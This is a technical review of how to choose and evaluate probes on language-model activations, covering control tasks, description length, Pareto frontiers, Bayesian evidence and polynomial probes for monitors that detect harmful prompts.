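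### Results that depend on the size of the dataset

In a large enough corpus, a probe that could memorise the whole vocabulary would probably have a shorter code at layer 0 for the control task than for the linguistic task. Ambiguous words such as "love" keep adding bits to the linguistic task's code however much text the probe has seen. A random tag adds none once the probe has memorised it, and new words become rarer as the corpus grows.

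Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, make this a general objection. Suppose each input is a string of 1,000 random bits, and the label is 1 if a certain fixed subset of those bits has an odd sum. One representation is the label with a 10 per cent chance of error, and the other is the raw string. A probe on the noisy label is right 90 per cent of the time from the start, and encoding each label takes 0.47 bits however many examples it sees. A suitable learner on the raw strings needs about 1,000 bits in total, because it can solve for the subset after seeing 1,000 linearly independent strings. The online code is therefore shorter with the noisy label up to about 2,100 examples, and shorter with the raw string after that.

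They propose that researchers first state what loss would count as solving the task. One of their measures is the number of examples a probe needs to reach that loss. The other is the total loss above that level while the probe is learning. If the target is 0.1 bits per label, a probe on the noisy label never reaches it, and a probe on the raw string needs about 1,000 examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Choosing the target still takes judgement, but the choice is explicit.

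### The case for the most accurate probe

All of these methods penalise a probe for being able to memorise. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should do the opposite and use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tags $T$ and the activations $R$, which is the drop in uncertainty about a tag from seeing the activations:

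$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than $H(T \mid R)$, the uncertainty about the tag that remains given the activations. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations hold about the tag, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.5 bits would give a valid but looser bound of 3.11 bits. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it.

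This argument is about held-out loss, so it doesn't support large probes as such. A probe that over-fits gives a looser bound. For each representation, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, which is ordinary model selection for prediction.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that repeats the tag it saw for each word in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Maximising selectivity therefore means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising, although learning words is a large part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had reported that the multilayer probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Environmental Systems", for plurals, which they took as a possible sign that it combined features too freely. Pimentel and colleagues reply that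 the multilayer probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler probe is more misleading.

The weakness of their position, as they recognise, is that the answer is known in advance. If a language model gives every word in every sentence a different vector, somebody with unlimited ability could recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors contain all the information about grammar that the sentence does. Whitney and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan even if nobody can break the code. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should work out how to measure how easily information can be extracted. Description length is one such measure.

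Their experiments also show a practical problem. To measure what context adds, they subtracted the loss of a probe on BERT from the loss of a probe on fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory this gain can't be negative, since BERT's activations also identify the word. The measured gain was 0.16 bits for English but -0.13 for Turkish, and it was negative in six of eleven languages. Each probe gives a valid lower bound on the information in its representation, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the gain. The negative values arose because, with limited data, the BERT probe fell further short of its ideal than the fastText probe did.

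Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction by writing the probe's loss as

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of tags given the activations and $q$ is the probe's. A loss of 0.5 bits could come from activations that leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty and a poor probe that adds 0.4, or from activations that leave 0.45 and a good probe that adds 0.05. The loss alone can't separate the two cases, so it does make sense to ask whether the activations or the probe deserve the credit.

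Zhu and Rudzicz's further claim is less convincing. They argue that selectivity and the gain over a control representation are equivalent criteria, but their proof assumes that control labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the activations identify the word and the word determines its label, which is why probes score far above chance. Over more than 10,000 probe settings per language, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly, but these low correlations are better evidence that all of the rankings are noisy.

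*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned the least by itself. The language model already encodes each word's identity, so a control score can't show how much the probe contributed.

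### Reporting the whole trade-off

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) do not try to choose a single probe. They argue that choosing by accuracy alone reveals more about the sentence than about the activations. Choosing by simplicity alone gives absurd results, because the simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors, which identify only the word.

They train many probes and keep the Pareto frontier, which is the set of probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and complexity. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and three probes have complexities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and accuracies of 90, 95 and 94 per cent. The third is more complex and less accurate than the second, so they drop it. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises the result in a single figure, here $0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.655$. The hypervolume is high if simple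 probes already do well on the representation.

The result depends on how complexity is measured. For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues use the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has rank 2 and nuclear norm 4. Halving every weight halves the nuclear norm but leaves the rank unchanged.

The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations. If a language model's activations were ten times as large, a probe could make the same predictions with a tenth of the norm. In these experiments, the one-hot baseline learned its word vectors along with the probe, and the stated penalty applied only to the probe's weights, so longer vectors could make that baseline look simpler than it was.

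Pimentel and colleagues use two other measures that work for any type of probe. Both record how accurately a probe can fit shuffled labels in training. The first shuffles only the labels of individual words, while the second also shuffles the words of the text. Unlike a control task, shuffling breaks the link between repeated words and their labels. No probe could then beat chance on new text, so the measures have to use training accuracy.

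The part-of-speech frontiers showed one-hot and fastText vectors beating BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a dictionary lookup already gets 86 per cent of English tags right. They then tested full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to recover the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. Under the label-shuffling measure, the English hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. FastText stayed slightly ahead of BERT only in Marathi, at 0.27 against 0.25.

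They also object that a description length depends on the prior, which a researcher could choose to make a favoured probe look simple. The objection applies to the variational code, where the prior is explicit. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length still depends on the probe's starting values and training procedure. With a Pareto frontier, researchers don't have to commit to one exchange rate between accuracy and complexity, though anyone who needs a single probe still has to pick a point on the frontier.

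### Repeated words in successive blocks

The length of the online code is a correct count of bits even if the examples depend on one another, because each block is encoded using only what Bob already knows. But when the examples are dependent, the code may be short either because the activations have a simple relation to the labels or because the same items recur.

Voita and Titov's control task directly demonstrates that a probe can compress labels by recognising words from earlier blocks, even when the labels have no pattern apart from repetition. At layer 0, the online code took 302,000 bits, a 17-fold compression compared with a code that uses the same number of bits for every label. With that uniform code, 302,000 bits would be enough for only about 55,000 of the 950,000 labels.

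The order of the examples can affect the description length more than the task does. Suppose the 400 words in the three-block example are 100 different words, each assigned one random tag and occurring four times, in random order. With a probe that memorises perfectly, the code uses 2 bits for a word that was absent from earlier blocks and none for one that was present. About 42 words in the second block and 25 in the third are new, so the total is about 333 bits, less than the 364 bits for the real tags. If each word's four occurrences fall in the same block, the probe can never reuse what it has memorised, and the code takes the full 800 bits.

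Repeated words can also make the code shorter for a larger probe. On random tags at layer 0, widening a single hidden layer from 50 to 1,000 units shortened Voita and Titov's online code from 438,000 to 275,000 bits. On real tags, the same change lengthened it slightly, from 164,000 to 166,000 bits. Repeated words therefore didn't favour the larger probe for real tags on this task, but they could do so where the real labels are harder to predict and easier to memorise.

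As in cross-validation, the remedy is to keep each group whole, within a single block. Keeping sentences whole stops the probe from training on some words of a sentence and then encoding their neighbours, but common words still recur in every block. Keeping all occurrences of a word together removes that repetition too. Averaging the code length over many random orders would reduce its variance but leave the repeats in place. Voita and Titov don't state how they ordered their examples, and a limited search found no study that compares grouped and ungrouped blocks. Random blocks are a fair test of a tagger meant for ordinary English, where memorised words are useful, but blocks with no words in common are better for testing whether the activations encode grammar beyond word identity.

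### Control tasks on newer language models

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) comes closest to a grouped test. It measures selectivity throughout the training of two Pythia language models. For tasks about short word sequences, no sequence appears in both the training and test sets. Memorised labels therefore don't help the control probe, which does worse than predicting the average, so selectivity is higher than the real score. On two tasks about grammatical dependencies, selectivity is negative throughout training because memorising a random label for each word is easier than predicting the real labels. Selectivity still rises on these tasks as the models train, so its trend is more informative than its sign.

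*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns one random tag per word, as Hewitt and Liang did, but other recent work has loosened the definition of a control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as random labels for inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D, and reports selectivity above 25 points at the position where the model answers and below 10 at an intermediate one. If no question occurs in both training and test data, even an enormous probe can only reach chance accuracy on these labels, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance and gives no information about the probe's capacity. The same caution applies to *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which found lower accuracy on randomly sampled labels in all five of its tasks and concluded that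 its multilayer probes were selective.

Some researchers cite the original results as a reason to use a linear probe and skip the control. *How Much is Left?* (2026) does so for probes that predict how much text a model has left to write. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on counting the letters in words, adds that its training and test words don't overlap. The lack of overlap is the stronger reason, because a linear probe on ELMo got 71 per cent of random tags right. Researchers seem to use description length much less often. A limited search found one use from 2025 or 2026, in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which applies the online code to features from explanations of a model's output instead of to the model's activations.

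*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea most carefully. Its probes predict whether inserting an activation vector from a written-out chain of reasoning lets the model recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between vectors and labels. The paper also keeps all vectors from one question in the same fold. Against the second control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, averaging 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, with probe performance measured as the probability of ranking a successful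 vector above an unsuccessful one.

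## Bayesian evidence as a way to select a probe

A Pareto frontier shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity but does not determine which probe to use. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) chooses the probe with the highest evidence, which is the probability a model assigns to the data, averaged over the model's parameters. A limited search found no paper that more directly uses a complexity-penalising criterion to choose a probe for a language model.

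"Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias" treats the representation (a language model's activations, or simpler word vectors) and the probe as one model. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some predictions before it has seen any labels. The paper argues that probing should measure how well a representation's inductive bias suits a task.

### The evidence of a representation and a probe

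For a representation $R$ and a probe specification $P$, the evidence is

$$p(y \mid R, P) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid h_i, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that $R$ produces for example $i$, $y_i$ is the label and $\theta$ is the probe's weights. The specification covers the architecture and the prior over the weights. A normal prior centred on zero is equivalent to weight decay, and its precision $\lambda$ (one divided by the variance) is the strength of the penalty. Immer and colleagues find the specification with the highest evidence separately for each representation, so two representations can have different probes. They then compare the representations by their highest evidence.

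The evidence penalises both rigid and flexible probes because the probabilities a model gives to all possible labellings must add up to one. Suppose ten texts each have two activations and a yes-or-no label, which allows 1,024 labellings. A linear probe without an intercept can produce 20 of them, by Cover's formula. If its prior favours very large weights, it gives those 20 an average probability of nearly 0.05 each. A probe that can produce every labelling, and gives them all equal probability, gives each one about 0.001. A probe with fixed weights that gives each of its predicted labels a probability of 0.99, and is wrong about three, gives the observed labelling a probability of about 0.0000009. If the observed labelling is among the 20, the linear probe will usually have the highest evidence.

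### The Laplace approximation

The integral has no exact solution for these probes. Immer and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces the peak of the integrand by a normal curve with the same height and curvature:

$$\log p(y \mid R,P) \approx \ell(\theta^*) + \log p(\theta^*) + \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\log|H|$$

The peak $\theta^*$ is the set of weights that training with weight decay is meant to find, and $k$ is the number of weights. The first term is the log-likelihood, which measures fit. The second measures how plausible $\theta^*$ is under the prior. The last two give the logarithm of the peak's volume, which is small if the curvature matrix $H$ is large, because then only a narrow range of weights fits well.

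With a normal prior of precision $\lambda$, the terms combine into

$$\ell(\theta^*) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \log\frac{d_j+\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where the $d_j$ are the eigenvalues from the formula for effective degrees of freedom. The sum compares the width of the prior with the width of the posterior in each direction. A direction about which the data contain no information has $d_j = 0$ and costs nothing.

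For the earlier probe, with 100 directions of eigenvalue 90, 3,996 of eigenvalue 0.1 and $\lambda = 10$, the sum is a penalty of 135 points of log-likelihood. With 5,000 texts, the BIC penalty for the same 4,096 weights would be about 17,400 points.

BIC follows from the Laplace approximation when the sample is large. Each $d_j$ grows in proportion to $n$, so each logarithm in the sum grows like $\log n$. Dropping every term that doesn't grow with the sample leaves $\ell - \frac{k}{2}\log n$, and multiplying by -2 gives BIC. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that BIC ignores how far the data narrowed each weight.

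Neural probes need a further approximation because $H$ is too large. With 768 inputs and 100 hidden units, the first layer has 76,800 weights, so its curvature matrix has 5.9 billion entries. The probing experiments use a method from *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021), which approximates each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For this layer, the two matrices have about 600,000 entries in total.

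### Setting the penalty without validation data

Training loss can't set the strength of weight decay, because it is always lowest with no penalty at all. The evidence can, since a weaker penalty improves the fit but increases the cost of each direction. If the $d_j$ stay fixed, the best value satisfies

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{df}(\lambda)}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}$$

where $\text{df}(\lambda)$ is the effective degrees of freedom. The probe above has about 130 effective parameters at $\lambda = 10$. If its squared weights add up to 26, the formula gives a new $\lambda$ of 5. The developer retrains with that value, recomputes both quantities and repeats until $\lambda$ stops changing.

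In the example of the linear and quadratic probes, maximising the evidence selects the narrow prior that gave the quadratic probe odds of about 400 to 1, a lead of about 6 points in log evidence.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues adjust the penalties by gradient steps during training. Their method matched or outperformed cross-validation on standard regression and image-classification tasks. For the probes, the algorithm took 100 such steps after each of 500 passes through the data, with separate penalties for each layer. The researchers then chose between architectures by comparing the final evidence.

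### A sum of one-step-ahead predictions

By the chain rule of probability, the log evidence is also a sum of predictions:

$$\log p(y \mid R,P) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},R,P)$$

The evidence is a product of probabilities, one for each label. Each is the probability the probe gives that label after averaging over the posterior on its weights given the earlier labels. Suppose a probe ignores the activations and gives every word the same probability $q$ of being a noun, with a uniform prior on $q$. If the first three words are nouns, it gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 in turn. The evidence is their product, 1/4, which is also the average of $q^3$ over the prior.

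The negative log evidence in base 2 is the length of an online code that updates after every label. Voita and Titov's online code approximates this by retraining a single probe after each block of labels. Their variational code can't be shorter than the negative log evidence, and equals it only if its distribution over weights is the exact posterior.

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log evidence is $S(1) + S(2) + \dots + S(n)$, where $S(p)$ is the average log-probability per held-out example over every way of leaving out $p$ of the $n$ examples. The evidence gives the same weight to predictions from no training data as to predictions from all but one example. Tenfold cross-validation scores only probes trained on 90 per cent of the data, which are closer to the probe a developer will deploy.

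### Experiments on 28 tasks

Immer and colleagues tested the evidence on 28 tasks. The word-level tasks were to predict a word's part of speech, tense, number or case, and another was to label the grammatical relation between two words. These tasks covered English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. Four further tasks used English sentences or passages, for example to decide whether one text implies another.

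For words and relations, the researchers compared four representations: multilingual BERT, fastText, a new random vector for every example, and a fixed random vector for each distinct word. For sentences, they compared random vectors, fastText and five pretrained language models, including BERT and T5. The probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers of 100 units.

Neural probes usually had higher evidence than linear ones on the word and relation tasks. On two sentence tasks, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and RTE (whether one text implies another), the linear probe had the highest evidence for every representation. But the evidence on these tasks was barely higher than for random vectors, so the probes may have learned little beyond the most common label. Immer and colleagues suspect that averaging the word vectors of a text lost the information needed for them.

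The best representation depended on the task:

- FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish. Turkish words contain long chains of suffixes, and fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words, which may explain its advantage.
- BERT had higher evidence for case in every language except Turkish, and for grammatical relations in all six languages.
- T5 had the highest evidence on all four sentence tasks, though on three of them the differences between representations were generally small.

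Random vectors never had higher evidence than pretrained ones, and their best probe was always linear. This is an easy test, because a new random vector for each example contains no information about the word. The puzzle in Hewitt and Liang's work came from a network with random upper layers, which still preserves a word's identity. The fixed random vectors are a closer comparison to that network, and they had higher evidence than the new random vectors, as one would expect, because a probe can use them to learn each word's most common label.

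Linear probes also over-fitted. When the researchers weakened the penalty on linear probes trained on BERT's activations for German, the gap between training and test loss widened and the evidence fell. They then gave each weight its own penalty in a linear probe for English parts of speech. For every representation, maximising the evidence pushed one group of weights almost to zero and kept another. They conjecture that the best probes may often be linear ones that use only part of the representation.

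### The link to the likelihood-ratio test

In an appendix, Immer and colleagues describe their method as a likelihood-ratio test. If two pairs $M$ and $M'$ of a representation and a probe are equally probable before anyone sees the labels, Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{p(M\mid y)}{p(M'\mid y)} = \frac{p(y\mid M)}{p(y\mid M')}$$

and the researcher picks $M$ if the ratio exceeds one. They cite Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that, for two fully specified hypotheses, no other test with the same false-positive rate detects a true alternative more often. Averaging over a fixed prior does specify each hypothesis fully, since each pair then gives one definite probability to every labelling.

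The ratio of evidences can compare probes that aren't nested, unlike the test based on Wilks's theorem, but a threshold of one doesn't keep the false positive rate at 5 per cent. Neyman and Pearson's guarantee also doesn't apply if the researcher tunes the penalties on the same labels, because the penalties set the priors, which are then not fixed in advance.

### Dependence on the prior

Fong and Holmes show how a vague prior can lead to under-fitting. They generated 100 points from a straight line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. With a prior variance of 1 for each coefficient other than the intercept, the log evidence was -156.3 for the line and -158.8 for the constant, correctly favouring the line. With a prior variance of 10,000, the line's log evidence fell to -160.8, so the evidence favoured the constant. A hundred points would determine the line well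 under either prior. The drop comes mostly from the first few predictions, when the vague prior allows implausibly steep lines.

They suggest scoring a model only on the predictions it makes after training on part of the data. When they reserved the first 10 per cent for training, the line scored best under all three priors they tried.

Tuning the prior keeps it from being needlessly vague, but it can also over-fit. Lotfi and colleagues give the extreme case of a prior concentrated on one over-fitted set of weights. The evidence is then high because the model can produce little except the training labels. Tuning only a few penalties, one for each layer's weights or biases, leaves little room for over-fitting. Tuning a separate penalty for each weight leaves much more, because there are as many penalties as weights and the evidence doesn't average over the penalties.

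### The quality of the Laplace approximation

For a linear probe with weight decay, the posterior has a single peak, and the Laplace approximation is usually good when there is plenty of data. A hidden layer creates many peaks, because reordering its 100 units, or reversing the signs of a unit's input and output weights, leaves the probe's predictions unchanged. This gives $100! \times 2^{100}$ equivalent versions of the probe, and the Laplace approximation includes only one of them. If the peaks don't overlap, it underestimates the log evidence by about 433 points for one hidden layer. This biases the comparison towards linear probes, so it can't explain why neural probes usually won. Hidden layers also make a probe singular, so a peak may not be shaped like a normal curve.

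The approximation is also sensitive to a weak penalty. In the example with 4,096 weights, reducing $\lambda$ from 10 to 0.1 raises the deduction for the directions from 135 points to about 1,725, even if the probe's predictions hardly change.

Lotfi and colleagues found this sensitivity when they compared 25 image-recognition networks. With a strong fixed penalty, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. With weaker penalties the correlation became negative, although the penalty had little effect on accuracy. Tuning a single penalty made the correlation positive again across all the networks, but it stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks. Tuning a separate penalty for each layer made the overall correlation stronger. The probing experiments tuned their penalties layer by layer, so they used the most favourable version of the method.

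### Evidence and generalisation

Lotfi and colleagues' main objection is that the evidence measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas a developer wants to know how well the trained model will predict new data. This objection would apply even if researchers could compute the evidence exactly.

They illustrate this with curves made of sine and cosine waves. The data came from a model with nine frequencies, and they compared models with three and nine. Both models had a prior variance of 1 for every coefficient, although the true coefficients were mostly much smaller. From about 50 points onwards, the nine-frequency model predicted the next point better. The evidence nevertheless favoured three frequencies up to 297 points, because it still included the larger model's poor early predictions. When they gave the larger model a prior that matched the true coefficients,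 it predicted well at every sample size.

This example also shows that a model can need fewer examples to predict well and still have lower evidence, if its first predictions are bad enough. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) claims that such models have higher evidence.

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional evidence, which drops the first $m-1$ terms of the chain rule:

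$$\log p(y_m,\dots,y_n \mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1},M) = \sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M)$$

With 100 points, the ordinary log evidence was 53.8 for three frequencies and 28.9 for nine. The conditional version, which trains on about 85 points and scores only the last ones, was 11.5 for three and 28.9 for nine. This conditional evidence correlated positively with the accuracy of the image networks under both strong and weak penalties, except for some large networks that were overconfident.

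This is essentially the remedy that Fong and Holmes had suggested, and it brings the evidence close to cross-validation. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that a developer who wants good predictions might as well use validation loss. In the image experiments, validation loss tracked test performance better than the conditional evidence did. Lotfi and colleagues had computed validation loss by mistake in the neural-network experiments in the first version of their paper, and later corrected the error. The blog post also reports a small regression experiment in which no criterion was reliable at every sample size.

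Defenders of the evidence point to theorems that bound a model's expected loss on new data in terms of its evidence. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites these bounds and calls the debate "far from concluded". The bounds support choosing a model with high evidence, provided that its predictions average over the posterior, but they don't guarantee that the model with the highest evidence predicts best. For a monitoring probe, held-out loss is a more direct measure of how well the probe predicts on new data. The evidence is more useful when labels are too scarce to set some aside, or when there are many penalties to tune.

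### Repeated words and shared errors

Immer and colleagues assume independent examples. The product inside the integral requires labels to be independent once the weights are fixed. Repeated words are therefore harmless if the probe can express each word's true tag probabilities, but they cause problems when the probe makes the same error at each occurrence.

Suppose a linear probe gives the correct tag of one unusual word a probability of 0.4, while a neural probe gives it 0.9. Each occurrence of the word adds 0.81 to the neural probe's lead in log-likelihood. If the penalty for the neural probe's extra flexibility is 10 points, 13 occurrences are enough to outweigh it, even if learning this exception doesn't improve the probe's predictions for any other word.

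Frequent words could therefore have helped neural probes win on the word-level tasks. Immer and colleagues reserved 35 per cent of the vocabulary for testing, so no test word appeared in training. But their published comparison of evidence with test loss covers only linear probes with different penalties, so it doesn't show whether the winning neural probes also predicted unseen words better.

Copying the texts in the two-probe example shows how large the effect can be when the researcher tunes the penalty each time:

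| Copies of each text | Lead of the quadratic probe in log evidence | Size of quadratic weights, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 45% |
| 2 | 37 | 73% |
| 5 | 162 | 89% |

The copies make the evidence more one-sided and also weaken the penalty, so the probe over-fits more. Copying does not change the weights fitted by unpenalised maximum likelihood.

Correlated errors can also produce strong evidence for weights that don't matter. With ten texts per prompt and a design effect of 3.7, the likelihood-ratio statistic for 55 irrelevant weights averages about 204. At that value, the tuned evidence favours the quadratic probe by 38 points. With independent texts, the statistic averages 55, and at that value the best penalty removes all the quadratic weights.

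One possible correction is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$ below one. Fong and Holmes show that a score built this way still gives the same total whatever order the examples come in. Setting $w$ to one divided by the design effect exactly undoes the effect of copying. In the regrouped example, this reduces the statistic from 100 to 27, so the quadratic weights disappear. But a single $w$ can't correct design effects that differ between directions. A researcher could instead add to the model a random offset for each prompt or word and average over it, so that the evidence accounts for the shared error. If the aim is only to predict new words, grouped cross-validation is simpler.

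### Later uses in adapters and reward models

A limited search found no later study that uses the evidence to choose the architecture of a language-model probe or the size of a reward model. Researchers have used the Laplace approximation to tune penalties and estimate uncertainty. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies it to the weights of a trained adapter and sets the prior precision by maximising the evidence, without a validation set. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues start from the precision that maximises the evidence, then tune it on validation data.

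Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) use the same approximation in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* to discourage over-optimisation. The approximation gives a variance as well as a reward for each answer, and they subtract a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the reward. Coste and colleagues did much the same with ensembles, but this method needs only one reward model.

In their gold-reward experiment, a 70-million-parameter reward model chose among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, gold reward eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Both penalties improved results considerably. The experiment kept the reward model's size fixed, so it tests the uncertainty estimates rather than the use of Bayesian evidence to choose capacity.

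## Polynomial and production probes for monitoring language models

A monitor only has to predict well, so developers mostly choose probes by their performance on held-out texts. In four studies from 2025 and 2026, more flexible probes often did slightly better on texts like the training data. Some of these gains disappeared on different kinds of text, and the choice of layer or of how to combine the tokens sometimes mattered more than the probe's flexibility.

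### Truncated polynomial probes

Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe one order at a time. If $z$ is the average activation vector of a prompt, the score of their probe up to order $n$ is

$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k$$

The first two terms are the linear probe. Order 2 adds the squares of $R$ weighted sums of activations, order 3 adds the cubes of $R$ other sums, and so on. Squaring a sum multiplies its activations together, so the single term $(z_1 - z_2)^2$ can detect the language mismatch in the earlier example.

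This low-rank form keeps the probe small. The language model Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per layer, so an unrestricted fifth-order term would need about $4.5 \times 10^{18}$ weights. With $R = 64$, each order after the first adds 344,128 parameters, which brings the total from 5,377 for the linear probe to 1,381,889 for the full order-5 probe.

The researchers fit the linear probe by logistic regression and freeze its weights. They then train the order-2 weights to reduce the loss of the combined score, freeze those too, and repeat this for each order up to 5. Truncating the polynomial at any order therefore leaves a working probe. When they trained all five orders together, the truncated probes were unreliable.

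A developer can choose the order at run time, either once for all prompts or separately for each. In the second case, the monitor computes the linear score and stops if the probability of harm is below a threshold $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$. Otherwise it adds the next order and checks again. If 95 per cent of prompts stop after the linear score and the rest use all five orders, the average prompt needs about 74,000 parameters. On Gemma, stopping early in this way often gave results close to the full probe's. If the linear probe makes a confident mistake, the higher orders can't correct it, because the monitor stops before computing them.

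### What the higher orders added

Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts with 86,800 training and 1,700 test examples. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. Their bilinear probe is a low-rank quadratic probe with about a quarter of the order-5 probe's parameters, and their hidden-layer probe has about as many parameters as the order-5 probe.

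| Language model | Linear | Bilinear | Hidden layer | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The order-5 probe beat the linear probe by 0.9 points on average and the hidden-layer probe by 0.3. These figures are averages over five random seeds, but every seed used the same 1,700 test prompts. If two probes disagree on 5 per cent of the prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about half a point. By that rough standard, the higher orders made no measurable difference on Qwen and probably helped a little on the other three models.

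Validation scores overstated the order-5 probe's advantage over the linear probe. The validation set came from the training data, and scores on it were about 10 points higher than on the test set. The order-5 probe's average lead in validation was 1.3 points. On Qwen, its lead was 1.8 points in validation but almost nothing on the test set.

Changing the layer could help as much as going from a linear probe to an order-5 probe. The Llama probes in the table use layer 16. In a wider search, the linear and order-5 probes both had their best validation scores at layer 12, where they scored 84.6 and 84.8 on the test set. The linear probe at layer 12 therefore did slightly better than the order-5 probe at layer 16.

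The higher orders had larger effects on some kinds of prompt. On Gemma, they raised accuracy by almost 10 points for requests about people's private information and for prompts involving social stereotypes. These are the largest gains among many categories, so they probably overstate the gains to expect on new data. F1 also rose from 46 to 58 on ToxicChat, a dataset not used in training.

To choose the maximum order, Oldfield and colleagues trained one probe on Gemma up to order 10. The scores levelled off, and they used order 5 for the main experiments. They chose rank 64 after ranks 32, 64, 128 and 256 gave similar results; rank 1 often failed to improve on the linear probe. They set the learning rate, weight decay and dropout by grid search on validation data. They acknowledge that adding orders did not always improve the score. They did not test small datasets, where they expect the higher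 orders to need stronger regularisation.

### Testing one order against the next

Although each order is nested in the next, a standard likelihood-ratio test could never reject the linear probe in favour of the order-2 probe. As with AIC and large reward models, the fit can't improve enough to justify so many parameters. With about 69,000 training prompts, the test statistic can't exceed about 96,000, even if the order-2 probe predicts every label with certainty. The 5 per cent critical value for 344,128 extra parameters is about 345,500. The parameter count is also the wrong number of degrees of freedom, because the model is singular. If every $\lambda_{2,r}$ is zero, the vectors $u_{2,r}$ have no effect on the score.

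Training in stages causes a separate problem, even with a single extra weight. The standard test assumes that the developer fits all the weights of the larger model jointly, but frozen lower-order weights can't adjust to the new term. If the existing features explain a share $q$ of the new feature's variance, then near the peak of the likelihood, the gain from fitting in stages is only $1-q$ times the gain from fitting jointly.

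For example, if a weighted sum of activations follows a standard normal distribution, the sum explains 60 per cent of the variance of its cube. Adding the cube to a frozen linear probe therefore achieves only about 40 per cent of the possible gain. If the cube's true weight is zero, the 5 per cent threshold should be about 1.5 instead of the usual 3.84. A developer who used 3.84 would reject the linear probe too rarely.

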